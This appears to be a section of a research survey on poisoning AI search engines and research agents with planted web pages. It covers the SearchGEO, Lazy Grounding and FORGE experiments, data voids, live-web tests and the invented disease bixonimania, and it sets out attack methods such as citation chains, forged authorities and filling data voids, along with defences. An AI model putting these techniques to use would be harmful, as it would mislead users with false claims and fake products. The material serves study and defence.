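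Asking the model to check its own answers catches only part of the problem. For the questions on consumer technology, each model rated the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers without knowing which ones had followed an attack.

| Answers | GPT-5.4-mini's average rating | Average rating by the model that wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recommend the invented product | 0.747 | 0.796 |
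| Recommended the invented product | 0.297 | 0.609 |

The models rated their manipulated answers lower than their other answers, so self-assessment has some value. But they rated the manipulated answers far more leniently than the outside judge did. An operator who wants a model to review answers before users see them would do better to use a different model, ideally one that has not read the planted pages. These ratings came from language models, so they don't measure how many human readers would have noticed anything wrong.

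### True evidence for the wrong question

A search agent can also reach a false answer from true pages. In an example from *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the question is how many studio albums the Argentine singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009. One page planted by the researchers correctly says that she released two between 2001 and 2009. An agent that answers "two" has applied a true statement to the wrong years, which the researchers call lazy grounding.

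The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had a language model change each question slightly so that it had a different answer. For each original question, they created ten pages that answered the rewritten version. In benchmarks that used web search, software mixed these pages with real Google results, ranked them all by similarity to the agent's query and returned the top ten. Three models then each answered the original questions three times with the planted pages and three times without them.

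Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall was on xbench, a set of questions that require a lot of searching, and the table gives the results for that benchmark.

| Model | Right answers, clean | Right answers, with planted pages | Answers taken from the neighbouring question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
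| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

Resistance to one kind of misleading evidence evidently doesn't carry over to another, since Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model here but the most vulnerable in SearchGEO. The reason may be that Gemini rarely opened the planted pages. In the researchers' logs of 100 sampled runs per model, planted snippets appeared in every run, but Gemini opened at least one planted page in only two runs, compared with 74 for Tongyi, an open-weight research model from Alibaba. Leaving a page unopened offered less protection in SearchGEO, where the planted text was already among the search results.

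In nine of the 12 combinations, models adopted the neighbouring answer more often on questions they had got wrong without any planted pages. This fits the general pattern that weak knowledge makes a model easier to mislead. But the planted pages sometimes helped. Gemini's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 43.0 to 52.3 per cent, and in at least one case the model used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one.

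Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's exact conditions in mind and to state what each piece of evidence supported. With this prompt, the model adopted the neighbouring answer in 14.3 per cent of runs, down from 20.7 per cent. Its accuracy with the planted pages rose only from 52.0 to 53.7 per cent, so many of the answers the prompt changed must still have been wrong.

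People checked 40 of the rewritten questions and confirmed 34 of the new answers, so some of the planted evidence may have been false. None of the 40 new answers was correct for the original question, so the agents' errors were real whether or not the evidence was true. The study used questions with one right answer and did not test recommendations, but the researchers point out that a seller could publish an accurate page about a product that fails one of the buyer's requirements. Fact-checking the page would not reveal this problem, but an assessor can test for it by planting an accurate description of an invented laptop that costs $900 and asking for the best laptop under $800.

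### How planted claims become premises in long reports

A planted page has more ways to affect the result of a deep-research agent, because what the agent reads early on influences what it searches for next. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with gpt-researcher, an open-source agent running on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. In one example, a user asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claimed that the mainstream approach had failed and that sonofusion, which tries to produce fusion with sound waves, was taking over. After reading them, the agent set itself the task of investigating sonofusion, and that search was likely to bring up more of the planted documents.

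The researchers wrote five such documents for each of 25 questions. Each document argued for one step of the false story, and later documents cited earlier ones. The documents then competed with real search results for a fixed number of places.

A simple success rate would not capture how much of a long report the documents had affected. The researchers therefore had a language model extract 30 claims from each report and decide which of them matched the planted ones. They gave a plain factual claim a weight of 4 and a claim that frames the whole subject a weight of 8, with recommendations, comparisons and causal claims in between. The score is

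share of the report affected = total weight of the matching claims / total weight of all the claims

If a report has 20 factual and 10 framing claims, the total weight is 160. Five matching framing claims would give a score of 40/160, or 25 per cent, although they are only a sixth of the claims. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, but other weightings gave the same overall pattern. People checked 300 of the decisions about which claims matched and agreed with 94.7 per cent of them.

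With five planted documents, the average score was 26.4 per cent. It was highest for questions about future trends, at 35.1 per cent, and lowest for comparisons of methods, at 14.2 per cent, but each type had only five questions. The researchers describe their scores as upper bounds because the simulated search did not consider a website's reputation or filter out spam.

#### Deeper research hides the source

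The researchers also varied how many rounds of research the agent carried out, this time with three planted documents. The total score stayed between 13 and 16 per cent. After a single round, the planted material mostly affected how the report framed its subject, but with more rounds, more of it appeared as plain factual claims.

In a report on industrial policy based on two rounds of research, the agent wrote about "recent theoretical advances" that challenge the idea of a neutral market. A sceptical reader might have looked up these supposed theories. In the report from four rounds, the agent presented the same story as established mechanisms and measurements. It had summarised its own summaries and lost the wording that showed where the claims came from.

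#### The plan matters more than the number of documents

To find out how the planted documents influenced the agent, the researchers saved its research plans from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then reused each plan while changing the number of planted documents available to the agent's searches.

| Source of the plan | One document available | Five documents available |
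|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Under the first plan, four extra documents made no difference, probably because the agent rarely searched for anything they covered. Under the second plan, the score rose even when only one document was available. An assessor should therefore log the agent's follow-up questions as well as the pages it fetches. If a plan includes a topic that never appears in the clean runs, the planted documents may already have redirected the research.

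This result led the researchers to a simple defence, which they call Root Query Anchoring. Whenever the agent plans its next questions, the software shows it the user's original question again. On a subset of ten questions, this cut the average score from 38.5 to 18.3 per cent. The best of the three existing defences they tried, which has the agent retrieve more documents, cut it to 23.9 per cent. Root Query Anchoring also raised the reports' quality score from 0.50 to 0.62, apparently because the reports stayed closer to the subject.

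The defence also lowered the scores of two other open-source agents, from 15.9 to 6.6 per cent for DeerFlow and from 7.5 to 4.0 per cent for Perplexica. These averages are only rough because results varied so much between the ten questions. Pan and colleagues note that the defence does not remove planted documents from the evidence, and that an attacker could get around it by tying the documents more closely to the user's question. The agent would then find them while researching the question itself, without first turning to a subject like sonofusion.

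## Subjects on which little has been written

Germain's hot-dog ranking had hardly any competition on the web, and the invented products in SearchGEO had none. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for searches like these, where relevant material is scarce, missing or badly flawed. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) described the problem years before search engines began writing answers.

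One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a community of about 500 people in Texas. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Someone could probably have got a new page about the place onto that first page with a little search engine optimization. Few searchers would have looked further, since fewer than 3 per cent of Bing searches led to the second page of results.

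Most data voids are harmless because hardly anyone searches for those terms. They become dangerous when something prompts people to search, as in November 2017, when a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had falsely linked the town's name to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search results cut the headline off before the attribution. Manipulators can also prompt searches themselves, for instance by mentioning a term on talk radio so that listeners look it up.

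Golebiewski and boyd, in the 2019 edition of *Data Voids*, distinguish five kinds of void.

| Kind | How the gap arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a name before reporters have published anything reliable | Sutherland Springs |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase, publish pages about it and then spread the phrase | "Crisis actors" |
| Outdated terms | Writers abandon a term before searchers do | "Social justice", which hostile writers took over |
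| Fragmented concepts | Different wordings for one subject lead to separate sets of pages | Two phrases for a Vatican abuse scandal in 2018 |
| Problematic queries | Reliable sources rarely answer the question in its loaded form | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

According to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019), members of conspiracy forums coined "crisis actors" for the survivors and parents after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The phrase reached national news six years later, after another shooting. The name of an invented product is also a strategic new term. Germain's ranking doesn't fit any of the five kinds well, because it combined ordinary words that nobody else had combined. The list describes known tactics, and many other subjects have few pages about them.

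### Why scarcity matters twice

Scarcity makes it more likely both that the system fetches a planted page and that the model adopts its claim.

Suppose a system passes ten pages to the model, and only three relevant ones exist. A fourth gets in whatever its quality, as long as the search engine has indexed it and doesn't treat it as spam. The remaining places go to loosely related pages, like the weather entries for Harrold-Oklaunion. If ten thousand relevant pages exist, a new one has to outrank at least 9,991 of them. For a page that is equally likely to land at any rank, and with at least nine rivals,

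chance of getting one of the ten places = 10 / (number of rival pages + 1)

| Rival pages | Chance of getting one of the ten places |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 99 | 10% |
| 999 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

A page written for one particular question should do better than this, and a page on an unknown site will often do worse, but both generally still benefit from having few competing pages. Even when a search engine retrieves a planted page on a widely covered subject, it usually also retrieves several genuine pages that contradict it.

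Once a page has been retrieved, its effect depends on what the model already knows. In the worked example of Bayes' rule, a reader who started at 1000 to 1 against a claim was still only 1 per cent sure of it after reading the page. The chances of being retrieved and of being believed multiply, so on a subject with ten thousand rival pages and a reader that sceptical, the page would succeed 0.1 per cent × 1 per cent of the time, or once in 100,000. Real systems show much smaller differences between subjects, but a modest difference in each chance can still multiply into a large one.

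A subject with many rival pages is usually also well represented in the model's training data, but there are exceptions. For a question about yesterday's election, the search may return thousands of pages while the model has no prior knowledge of the event. When a question uses an outdated term or an unusual wording, the training data may cover the subject well, but the search finds almost nothing under that name. Of the five kinds, only a newly invented term reliably lacks both rival pages and prior knowledge.

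### The Fudan publication experiments

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues tested three topics on the live web. The first was an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to reduce cavitation (the formation of vapour bubbles) in fuel tanks in microgravity. Eight of ten AI search engines cited it. The second was an invented product, a split mechanical keyboard that was supposedly easier on the wrists. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles on all three topics contained markers, such as the names of non-existent institutes and suspiciously exact percentages.

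The researchers first had to rule out that the systems already had something to say about the topics. They measured this as

prior knowledge density = number of systems that gave a substantive answer before publication / number of systems

Two researchers independently judged whether each answer was substantive, meaning that it made at least one factual claim specific to the topic. For the concept and the keyboard, the density had to be below 0.05. With ten systems, a single substantive answer would have produced a density of 0.1, so no system could give one about either topic. The debate about programmers already had plenty of coverage, so the researchers required only that its markers be new. They also checked ordinary web searches for the markers.

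They then published one article per topic on each of nine publishing platforms, 27 in all, and asked the ten systems five questions about each topic every day for a week. The cite rate is the share of answers that linked to a planted article, and the marker rate is the share that contained at least one marker.

| Topic | Systems that cited a planted article | Cite rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation |
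|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

"After first citation" means the count for each system started on the day it first cited one of the articles. This separates how a system treats an article from how long it takes to find it, but leaves out every system that never cited an article on the topic. Over the whole week, only 176 answers on the three topics (17.5 per cent) cited a planted article, and 129 of those were about the invented concept.

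The contrast between the concept and the debate fits the scarcity explanation, but it compares only one concept with one debate, and Liu and colleagues point out that the topics also differed in the kind of question people would ask. The rates come from 205 answers about the concept and 85 about each of the other topics. Many of these are the same system's replies to the same questions on successive days, so the rates are less certain than they would be if the answers were independent.

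Systems also differed in what they did with an article after finding it. Once Grok began citing the concept, it did so in 30 of 32 answers, and 17 of the 32 contained a marker. Perplexity cited the concept in 13 of 35 answers but never reproduced a marker. DeepSeek cited none of the three topics. Counting only links would therefore overestimate how much of the planted text Perplexity passed on to its users.

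#### Ten more inventions

The researchers then repeated the test with ten harmless inventions, including a toy, a snack shop, a theme park and a television show. For each one, they published three articles and asked ten systems three questions a day for a week, which produced 2,100 answers in total. Nine of the ten inventions appeared in at least one answer. A planted article was cited in 32.4 per cent of the answers, and 28.8 per cent contained a marker.

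These rates, which cover the whole week and all ten systems, including those that never responded, are considerably higher than the 17.5 per cent in the first test. One likely reason is that every topic in the second test was a void. The researchers also picked the three publishing platforms that had worked best in the first test, so the result is closer to what a practised manipulator might achieve than to an average.

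The attack failed for a box for storing scented products. After a manual inspection, the researchers concluded that the systems had misread the product's name or rewritten it into something else. Query rewriting can therefore protect a system by accident when it replaces an unfamiliar name with a familiar one that has real pages. This protection is unreliable, since the attack worked with nine other names.

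Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could buy such a result. They paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote a fictitious imaging technique, and the vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it is weak evidence of how well such services work for a real brand in a crowded market.

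#### More articles, other sites and deleted pages

If one article can fill a gap in coverage, more articles may add relatively little. The researchers made up six similar military devices and published a different number of articles about each on the same platform.

| Articles published | Citations across ten systems | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 13.0 |
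| 10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 |

One device had twenty times as many articles as another and about five times as many citations. Each row is a different device, so some of the differences may come from the names or from when the search engines indexed the articles. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the devices, however many articles there were. Doubao and Wenxin peaked at 15.

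The choice of site mattered more than the number of articles. The researchers compared frequently and rarely cited platforms using matched articles about five real but little-visited travel destinations. The frequently cited platform came first in all five pairs, and the best result for a rarely cited platform came only after 20 posts.

AI search engines can keep citing a planted page after it has been deleted. The researchers deleted all 27 articles from the first test after the eleventh day and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations to the articles about the existing debate had stopped by the twelfth day, but Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol until the test ended. Several other systems also cited deleted articles occasionally, probably from cached copies or an outdated index. An operator who confirms that a page is false should therefore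 also remove the stored copy, then ask the question again.

### One page in each of 56 voids

Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi ran a larger experiment covering all five kinds of void. Two of the researchers drafted 90 false claims in business, health, law, politics and technology. The others rejected any that were potentially harmful or already had real coverage, which left 56. For each claim, the researchers published one page containing markers. They avoided medical advice, accusations against real people and existing conspiracy theories.

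Before publishing, they asked ChatGPT 23 of the questions. In 17 cases it denied the claim or said that no such thing existed. In the other six it connected the question to something real, and three of those answers contained unsupported claims. While the void was still empty, ChatGPT did better than older search engines, which never told users that there was not enough information, according to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, a later essay on the original research.

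Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, collecting 504 answers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the planted page, used its content without a link or only listed the link among its sources. By this measure, 31 per cent of the attacks succeeded, nearly all of them through citations. Answers that only listed the link made up 1.4 per cent of the total.

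The hosting site made the largest difference. High-visibility pages were on a site more than six years old, while medium-visibility pages were on new sites, and the researchers notified Google of them. They left low-visibility pages for search engines to discover.

| Visibility | Pages | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
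| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the low-visibility pages, the overall success rate was 42.3 per cent. The low-visibility pages all failed, which shows that a lack of other writing on a subject doesn't help an attacker whose page isn't indexed. Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three systems overall (p = 0.350). However, their model estimated separate effects for system and visibility, so it could not detect that Gemini favoured the older site far more strongly than ChatGPT did. The size of that gap is uncertain because the sites carried different claims.

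#### What users could do about it

The tone of the question made little difference. Planted content appeared in 34 per cent of answers to excited questions, 31 per cent for neutral ones and 28 per cent for sceptical ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The researchers could rule out any tone doubling or halving the odds of success relative to the average tone, but not a smaller effect.

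Sceptical questions produced more warnings. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 26.8 per cent expressed some doubt about it, such as noting that no official source had confirmed the claim. The share was 41 per cent for sceptical questions and 16 per cent for neutral ones. A user who asks a neutral question is therefore less likely to learn that the answer rests on a single unverified page.

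Users can also make the problem worse without noticing, because someone who has just read a persuasive forum post may well repeat its vocabulary. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the success rate rose from 31 to 39 per cent. A request to prioritise newer discussions raised the rate to 34 per cent, though ChatGPT's rate did not change.

All of these questions already contained the planted term or claim. The researchers give the example of a parent who has heard of a made-up supplement called Ulvexa and asks whether it is safe. They did not test whether the page would reach a parent who asks which supplements are safe. Many other pages answer that question, so the success rate would probably be much lower.

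### Which voids were easiest to fill

Success depended strongly on the kind of void. The table's odds ratios compare each kind with the average of all five, adjusted for visibility, system, tone, subject area and page features.

| Kind of void | Answers with planted content | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3.57 |
| Strategic new terms | 33 of 99 (33%) | 1.19 |
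| Outdated terms | 31 of 108 (29%) | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 29 of 108 (27%) | 0.74 |
| Problematic queries | 19 of 99 (19%) | 0.29 |

Only breaking news and problematic queries differed significantly from the average. Scarcity alone can't explain this, because invented terms would then have come first, since neither the web nor the model has anything on them. The breaking-news claims were about real events with plenty of coverage, although the specific claims had none. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. The researchers suggest that recency and the link to a real event both helped. Models may also treat a false detail about a real event as more plausible than a term absent from their training data, but the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

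One case suggests that very heavy coverage may protect an event from manipulation. The researchers made a nonsensical claim linking an acrylic-nails company to the Epstein files, and it appeared in just one of nine answers. The page carrying the claim had only medium visibility, though, so this is weak evidence.

Problematic queries presupposed a conspiracy, such as governments using 5G towers to move people to the countryside. The page about 5G was on the high-visibility site but never appeared in an answer. The researchers suggest that safeguards against conspiracy theories may have helped. The model's general knowledge could also have been enough. Nobody had written about this particular plot, but a model has learned a great deal about 5G towers and how people choose where to live.

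The five subject areas did not differ reliably (p = 0.116). Relative to the average area, the odds ratio was 1.92 for business, 1.08 for politics, 0.95 for law, 0.85 for health and 0.60 for technology. The technology result is significant on its own, but it is one of five comparisons, and subject area had no significant effect overall. With about 11 claims per area, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It also deliberately used subjects on which almost nothing had been written, so health questions in general may still be safer than business questions.

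Answers to legal questions included warnings more often than average (odds ratio 2.95), but the test for differences between areas was only just significant (p = 0.045) and covered just 149 answers.

After allowing for all the measured factors, about 37 per cent of the remaining variation came from some voids being easier to fill than others. For example, a claim that green jackets at a summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers, while a claim that infrared transfer between phones was making a comeback appeared in none. Both pages were on the high-visibility site. The kind of void and the subject area are therefore not enough to predict the result for a particular question.

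### Why the invented keyboard rarely got into answers

The result for the keyboard in Liu and colleagues' first test is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of data voids. Nobody had written about the keyboard and no system had information on it beforehand, yet its markers appeared in only 4 of 85 answers after the first citation, about as rarely as those for the well-covered debate.

Whether a system found the articles explains only part of the difference. Doubao gave 35 answers about the concept after first citing it, and 23 of them contained a marker, but only one of its 35 answers about the keyboard did. Although 31 answers about the keyboard cited a planted article, most of them left out the false claims.

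The most likely explanation is the kind of question the researchers asked. Their questions about the concept began with what it is, which only the planted articles could answer. They asked whether the keyboard suited a particular situation, how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it. Although the keyboard itself was a void, a model can answer much of this from what it knows about ergonomic keyboards and from reviews of real ones.

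The way the researchers measured success may also have affected the result. Apart from the product's full name, the keyboard's markers were mainly exact figures and a report number. A buyer's guide can draw on an article without repeating any of these, so the marker rate may understate the articles' influence. Models may also be more careful about recommending a purchase than about defining a term. But caution can't fully explain the result, because models in SearchGEO often recommended an invented product when several planted pages supported one another.

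The ten later inventions suggest that the keyboard was unusual even among products. Three of the ten were household products or toys.

| Invention | Answers citing a planted article (of 210) | Answers with a marker (of 210) |
|---|---|---|
| Smart door latch | 47 | 35 |
| Toy | 48 | 37 |
| Scent storage box | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the other seven | 84 | 76 |

The latch and the toy received fewer citations than the average shop, show or project. When systems cited articles about them, the articles' claims usually seem to have reached the answer, with about three answers containing a marker for every four that cited an article. For the keyboard, the ratio was about one in eight. These ratios are approximate because an answer can contain a marker without a link. Invented products may be harder to get cited than other invented subjects, perhaps because they compete with real products of the same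 type, but only the keyboard results suggest that models reject claims about them.

Neither study varied only the amount of existing coverage. Guerra and colleagues studied only voids, and they say a comparison with well-covered subjects would be difficult because success already varies so much between voids. Liu and colleagues changed the topic, the amount of coverage and the type of question together. A cleaner test would keep the claim and the question the same and change only the number of genuine pages in the search results. An operator could do this privately by altering the search results, as in SearchGEO.

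Until someone runs that test, an assessor should try at least two questions about any invented product, first asking for it by name and then asking for the best product of its type. A system may repeat the planted claims in answer to the first question but not the second, which is the one most customers will ask.

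## Health, finance, law, politics and product advice compared

Thousands of web pages cover subjects such as high blood pressure and rental deposits. A planted page on one of these subjects is less likely to change an AI search engine's answer, because the model has prior knowledge of the subject and can also draw on pages from hospitals, regulators and newspapers. Search companies also rank pages more strictly on subjects where a bad answer could do harm, and they can choose not to show an AI answer at all.

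Each of these protections has a gap. Prior knowledge helps only against claims that contradict it, and the claim that a new service recovers rental deposits contradicts nothing in housing law. Established publishers offer no protection against false claims about a term they have never written about. Strict ranking depends heavily on a site's reputation, so it does little to stop a false comment on a reputable forum. A rule against AI answers on a subject works only if the software correctly identifies questions about that subject.

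### Google's rules for sensitive subjects

Google's guidelines for the people it pays to rate search results use the term "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) for topics that could significantly affect someone's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Raters hold pages on these topics to a higher standard. Their ratings don't move individual pages up or down, but Google uses them to judge how well its ranking software works. According to Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) in *Does the Citation Matter?*, ordinary Google search ranks academic and government sites above commercial ones for health topics.

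In a blog post on 30 May 2024, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded to criticism of AI Overviews that had recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. She blamed the rock advice on a data void. She wrote that Google had since limited the overviews' use of satire and of user-generated content that could lead to misleading advice. Google also aimed not to show overviews for hard news, she wrote, and had refined the conditions for showing them on health questions.

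Nearly all health questions now meet those conditions. In mid-September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 of them to Google, with the location set to the United States, and an AI Overview appeared for 96.4 per cent. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which doctors wrote marking criteria for each question. They are longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words, and some describe emergencies. Google now withholds AI answers to so few health questions that doing so offers little protection, whatever it intended in 2024.

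The overviews also loosened the stricter ranking somewhat. They cited only 44.4 per cent of the pages in Google's top five results, even though overviews with sources cited an average of 8.5 pages each. Commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline appeared more often than in the ordinary results, and academic and government sources less often. The cited pages scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page names a qualified author or discloses its funding, but the differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

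### The same attack in four subjects

Nobody planted pages in that audit, so it can't show which subjects are easiest to manipulate. SearchGEO comes closer to showing this, because Chen and colleagues used the same six kinds of planted evidence on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Together, the 13 models gave 858 answers to attacked questions on each subject. The table sums the paper's per-model results. A shifted answer is one that moved clearly towards the attacker's claim without recommending the invented product.

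| Subject | Recommended the product | Shifted only | Affected either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer technology | 189 (22.0%) | 40 | 229 (26.7%) |
| Law | 166 (19.3%) | 12 | 178 (20.7%) |
| Health | 59 (6.9%) | 56 | 115 (13.4%) |
| Finance | 45 (5.2%) | 75 | 120 (14.0%) |

Models recommended the invented product about three to four times as often in law and consumer technology as in health and finance. Finance had the fewest recommendations of the product but the most shifted answers, so counting only recommendations would make it look safer than it is. If answers shifted by chance at the 2.5 per cent rate seen with hidden instructions, chance would account for about 20 of the 75 shifts in finance.

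The order of the subjects varied by model. Twelve of the 13 models recommended an invented product at least once. Eight of them did so most often in consumer technology and the other four in law. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended one in 47.0 per cent of legal cases and 25.8 per cent of technology cases, while Qwen3.6 Plus did so in 18.2 and 31.8 per cent. The order of health and finance also varied, but no model had a higher rate in either than in law or consumer technology. The gap between these two pairs of subjects is therefore more reliable than the order within each pair.

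The comparison still rests on only 11 questions per subject. The 858 answers come from different models answering those same 11 questions under different attacks, so two or three unusually easy questions could raise the rate for a whole subject.

All 44 questions also left room for a product or service in the answer. The researchers worded the legal questions as requests for help with a task, because a question about someone's rights leaves no natural place for a brand. The 19.3 per cent figure therefore measures how often models recommended an invented legal service, not how often they would misstate a landlord's duties, which a model may describe accurately.

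What models already know about a subject may explain much of why some subjects were easier to manipulate than others. An invented service for tenants can appear alongside a correct account of the law, so the model's legal knowledge gives it no reason to reject the service. The technology questions concerned products such as password managers and virtual private networks, which have so many brands that one more seems plausible. In finance, models have probably learned a great deal of standard advice against unfamiliar investments, which would count against an invented fund. This explanation is a guess, because the study didn't measure what the models knew about each subject beforehand.

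How well a subject resisted also depended on the planted evidence. Each figure in the next table comes from 143 answers.

| Planted evidence | Finance | Health | Law | Consumer technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forged authority | 2.1% | 7.0% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| False consensus among three pages | 10.5% | 8.4% | 42.0% | 38.5% |
| Citation chain of three pages | 18.2% | 23.1% | 42.0% | 65.7% |

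Finance would have looked almost immune if the test had used only one forged study, but the citation chain worked there in nearly one case in five. In health, three pages that merely agreed worked hardly more often than one forged authority, while three that cited one another worked about three times as often. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that models first check for a sign of authority.

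The data-void experiment by Guerra and colleagues suggests the opposite about technology, though not reliably. They asked about one named claim at a time, whereas SearchGEO asked for advice in crowded markets. The kind of question is evidently more informative than a label such as "technology".

### Common illnesses and an invented one

Well-funded publishers and strict ranking protect health searches, but only for the terms that doctors use. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and linked it to computer screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements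 thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine, which cites an article in Nature. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the condition, and others were about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

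In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she gave chatbots only symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Information about real conditions thus gave some protection to a user who described pink eyelids, but none to a user who had read the invented name and asked about it.

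Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how false material gets into training data, but its results don't show whether the chatbots got the material from training data or live search. The answers appeared within months of the posts, and Copilot searches the web, so retrieval probably explains at least some of them. The project didn't count how often the chatbots failed. The case also shows how a citation chain can form without anyone forging the citations. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström believes made the models treat it as more credible.

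Dietary supplements show the same boundary within a single topic. In the study by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, questions about weight-loss supplements brought up almost no user-generated pages. The team later asked 460 questions only about compounds that have little or no authoritative evidence behind them and mostly lack approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Co-STORM named a non-existent compound in a tenth of its reports on these questions. The two tests differed in other ways too, but the protection seems to have extended only about as far as official publishers' coverage.

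#### How much the model's medical knowledge helps

The audit of AI Overviews hints that Gemini answers many health questions mainly from what it learned in training. A language model graded the overviews by the doctors' criteria. Overviews with no sources earned 40.4 per cent of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources earned 39.2 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. An overview's score also had no measurable connection with how well the cited pages supported its statements. Agnoli and colleagues suggest reliance on training as one explanation. Another is that the cited pages were often out of date or incomplete.

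If Gemini does rely mainly on training, it would be hard to change its answer to a common health question by planting a page. The links under the answer would also be poor evidence of where it came from. After correcting for errors by their checking software, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7 per cent of the checkable cited statements, with a wide uncertainty range of 45 to 69 per cent.

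An AI search engine can resist manipulation and still give inaccurate answers. For 2,065 of the overviews, the doctors had named an inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2 per cent of these overviews contained such a claim. The overviews did better on emergencies, directing people to care with suitable urgency in 94.9 per cent of cases. An assessor who finds a dangerous medical answer therefore can't assume that somebody planted it, and should run the clean baseline first.

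A popular health question can have many wrong pages online before any attacker adds one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) draws on two collections built for research on health misinformation. For the questions it uses, these contained 422 documents that agreed with medical consensus and 296 harmful ones. The paper includes only questions with at least one document of each kind, so the share of harmful pages on the web as a whole is probably lower.

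False medical text can be very effective once it reaches a model. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injections changed the advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations between patients and commercial models. They succeeded in 33 of 36 scenarios of extreme harm, which included drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. Some of the injections contained forged guidelines and fake meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results). The experiment did not test web search, so it doesn't measure how often a search would retrieve such text or how much the genuine pages beside it would help.

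### Politics and breaking news

News organisations cover politics more thoroughly than almost any other subject, but they don't rebut every obscure falsehood. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and has few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33 per cent of the time. NewsGuard took this as evidence that the network was succeeding at "LLM grooming", the mass publication of text meant for language models to pick up.

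*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) found much less repetition of disinformation. Of the answers collected from four chatbots, 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the sources were unverified or disputed. The researchers attributed these cases to data voids rather than successful grooming.

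Differences in the questions explain part of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, in a leading way, and as someone who wanted to spread it would. The last two approaches make a model more likely to repeat the claim. NewsGuard also asked only about claims that the network was known to have pushed. Its rate is therefore closer to the risk for someone who has just seen such a claim and looks it up, while the lower rate is a better guide to ordinary political questions. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced.

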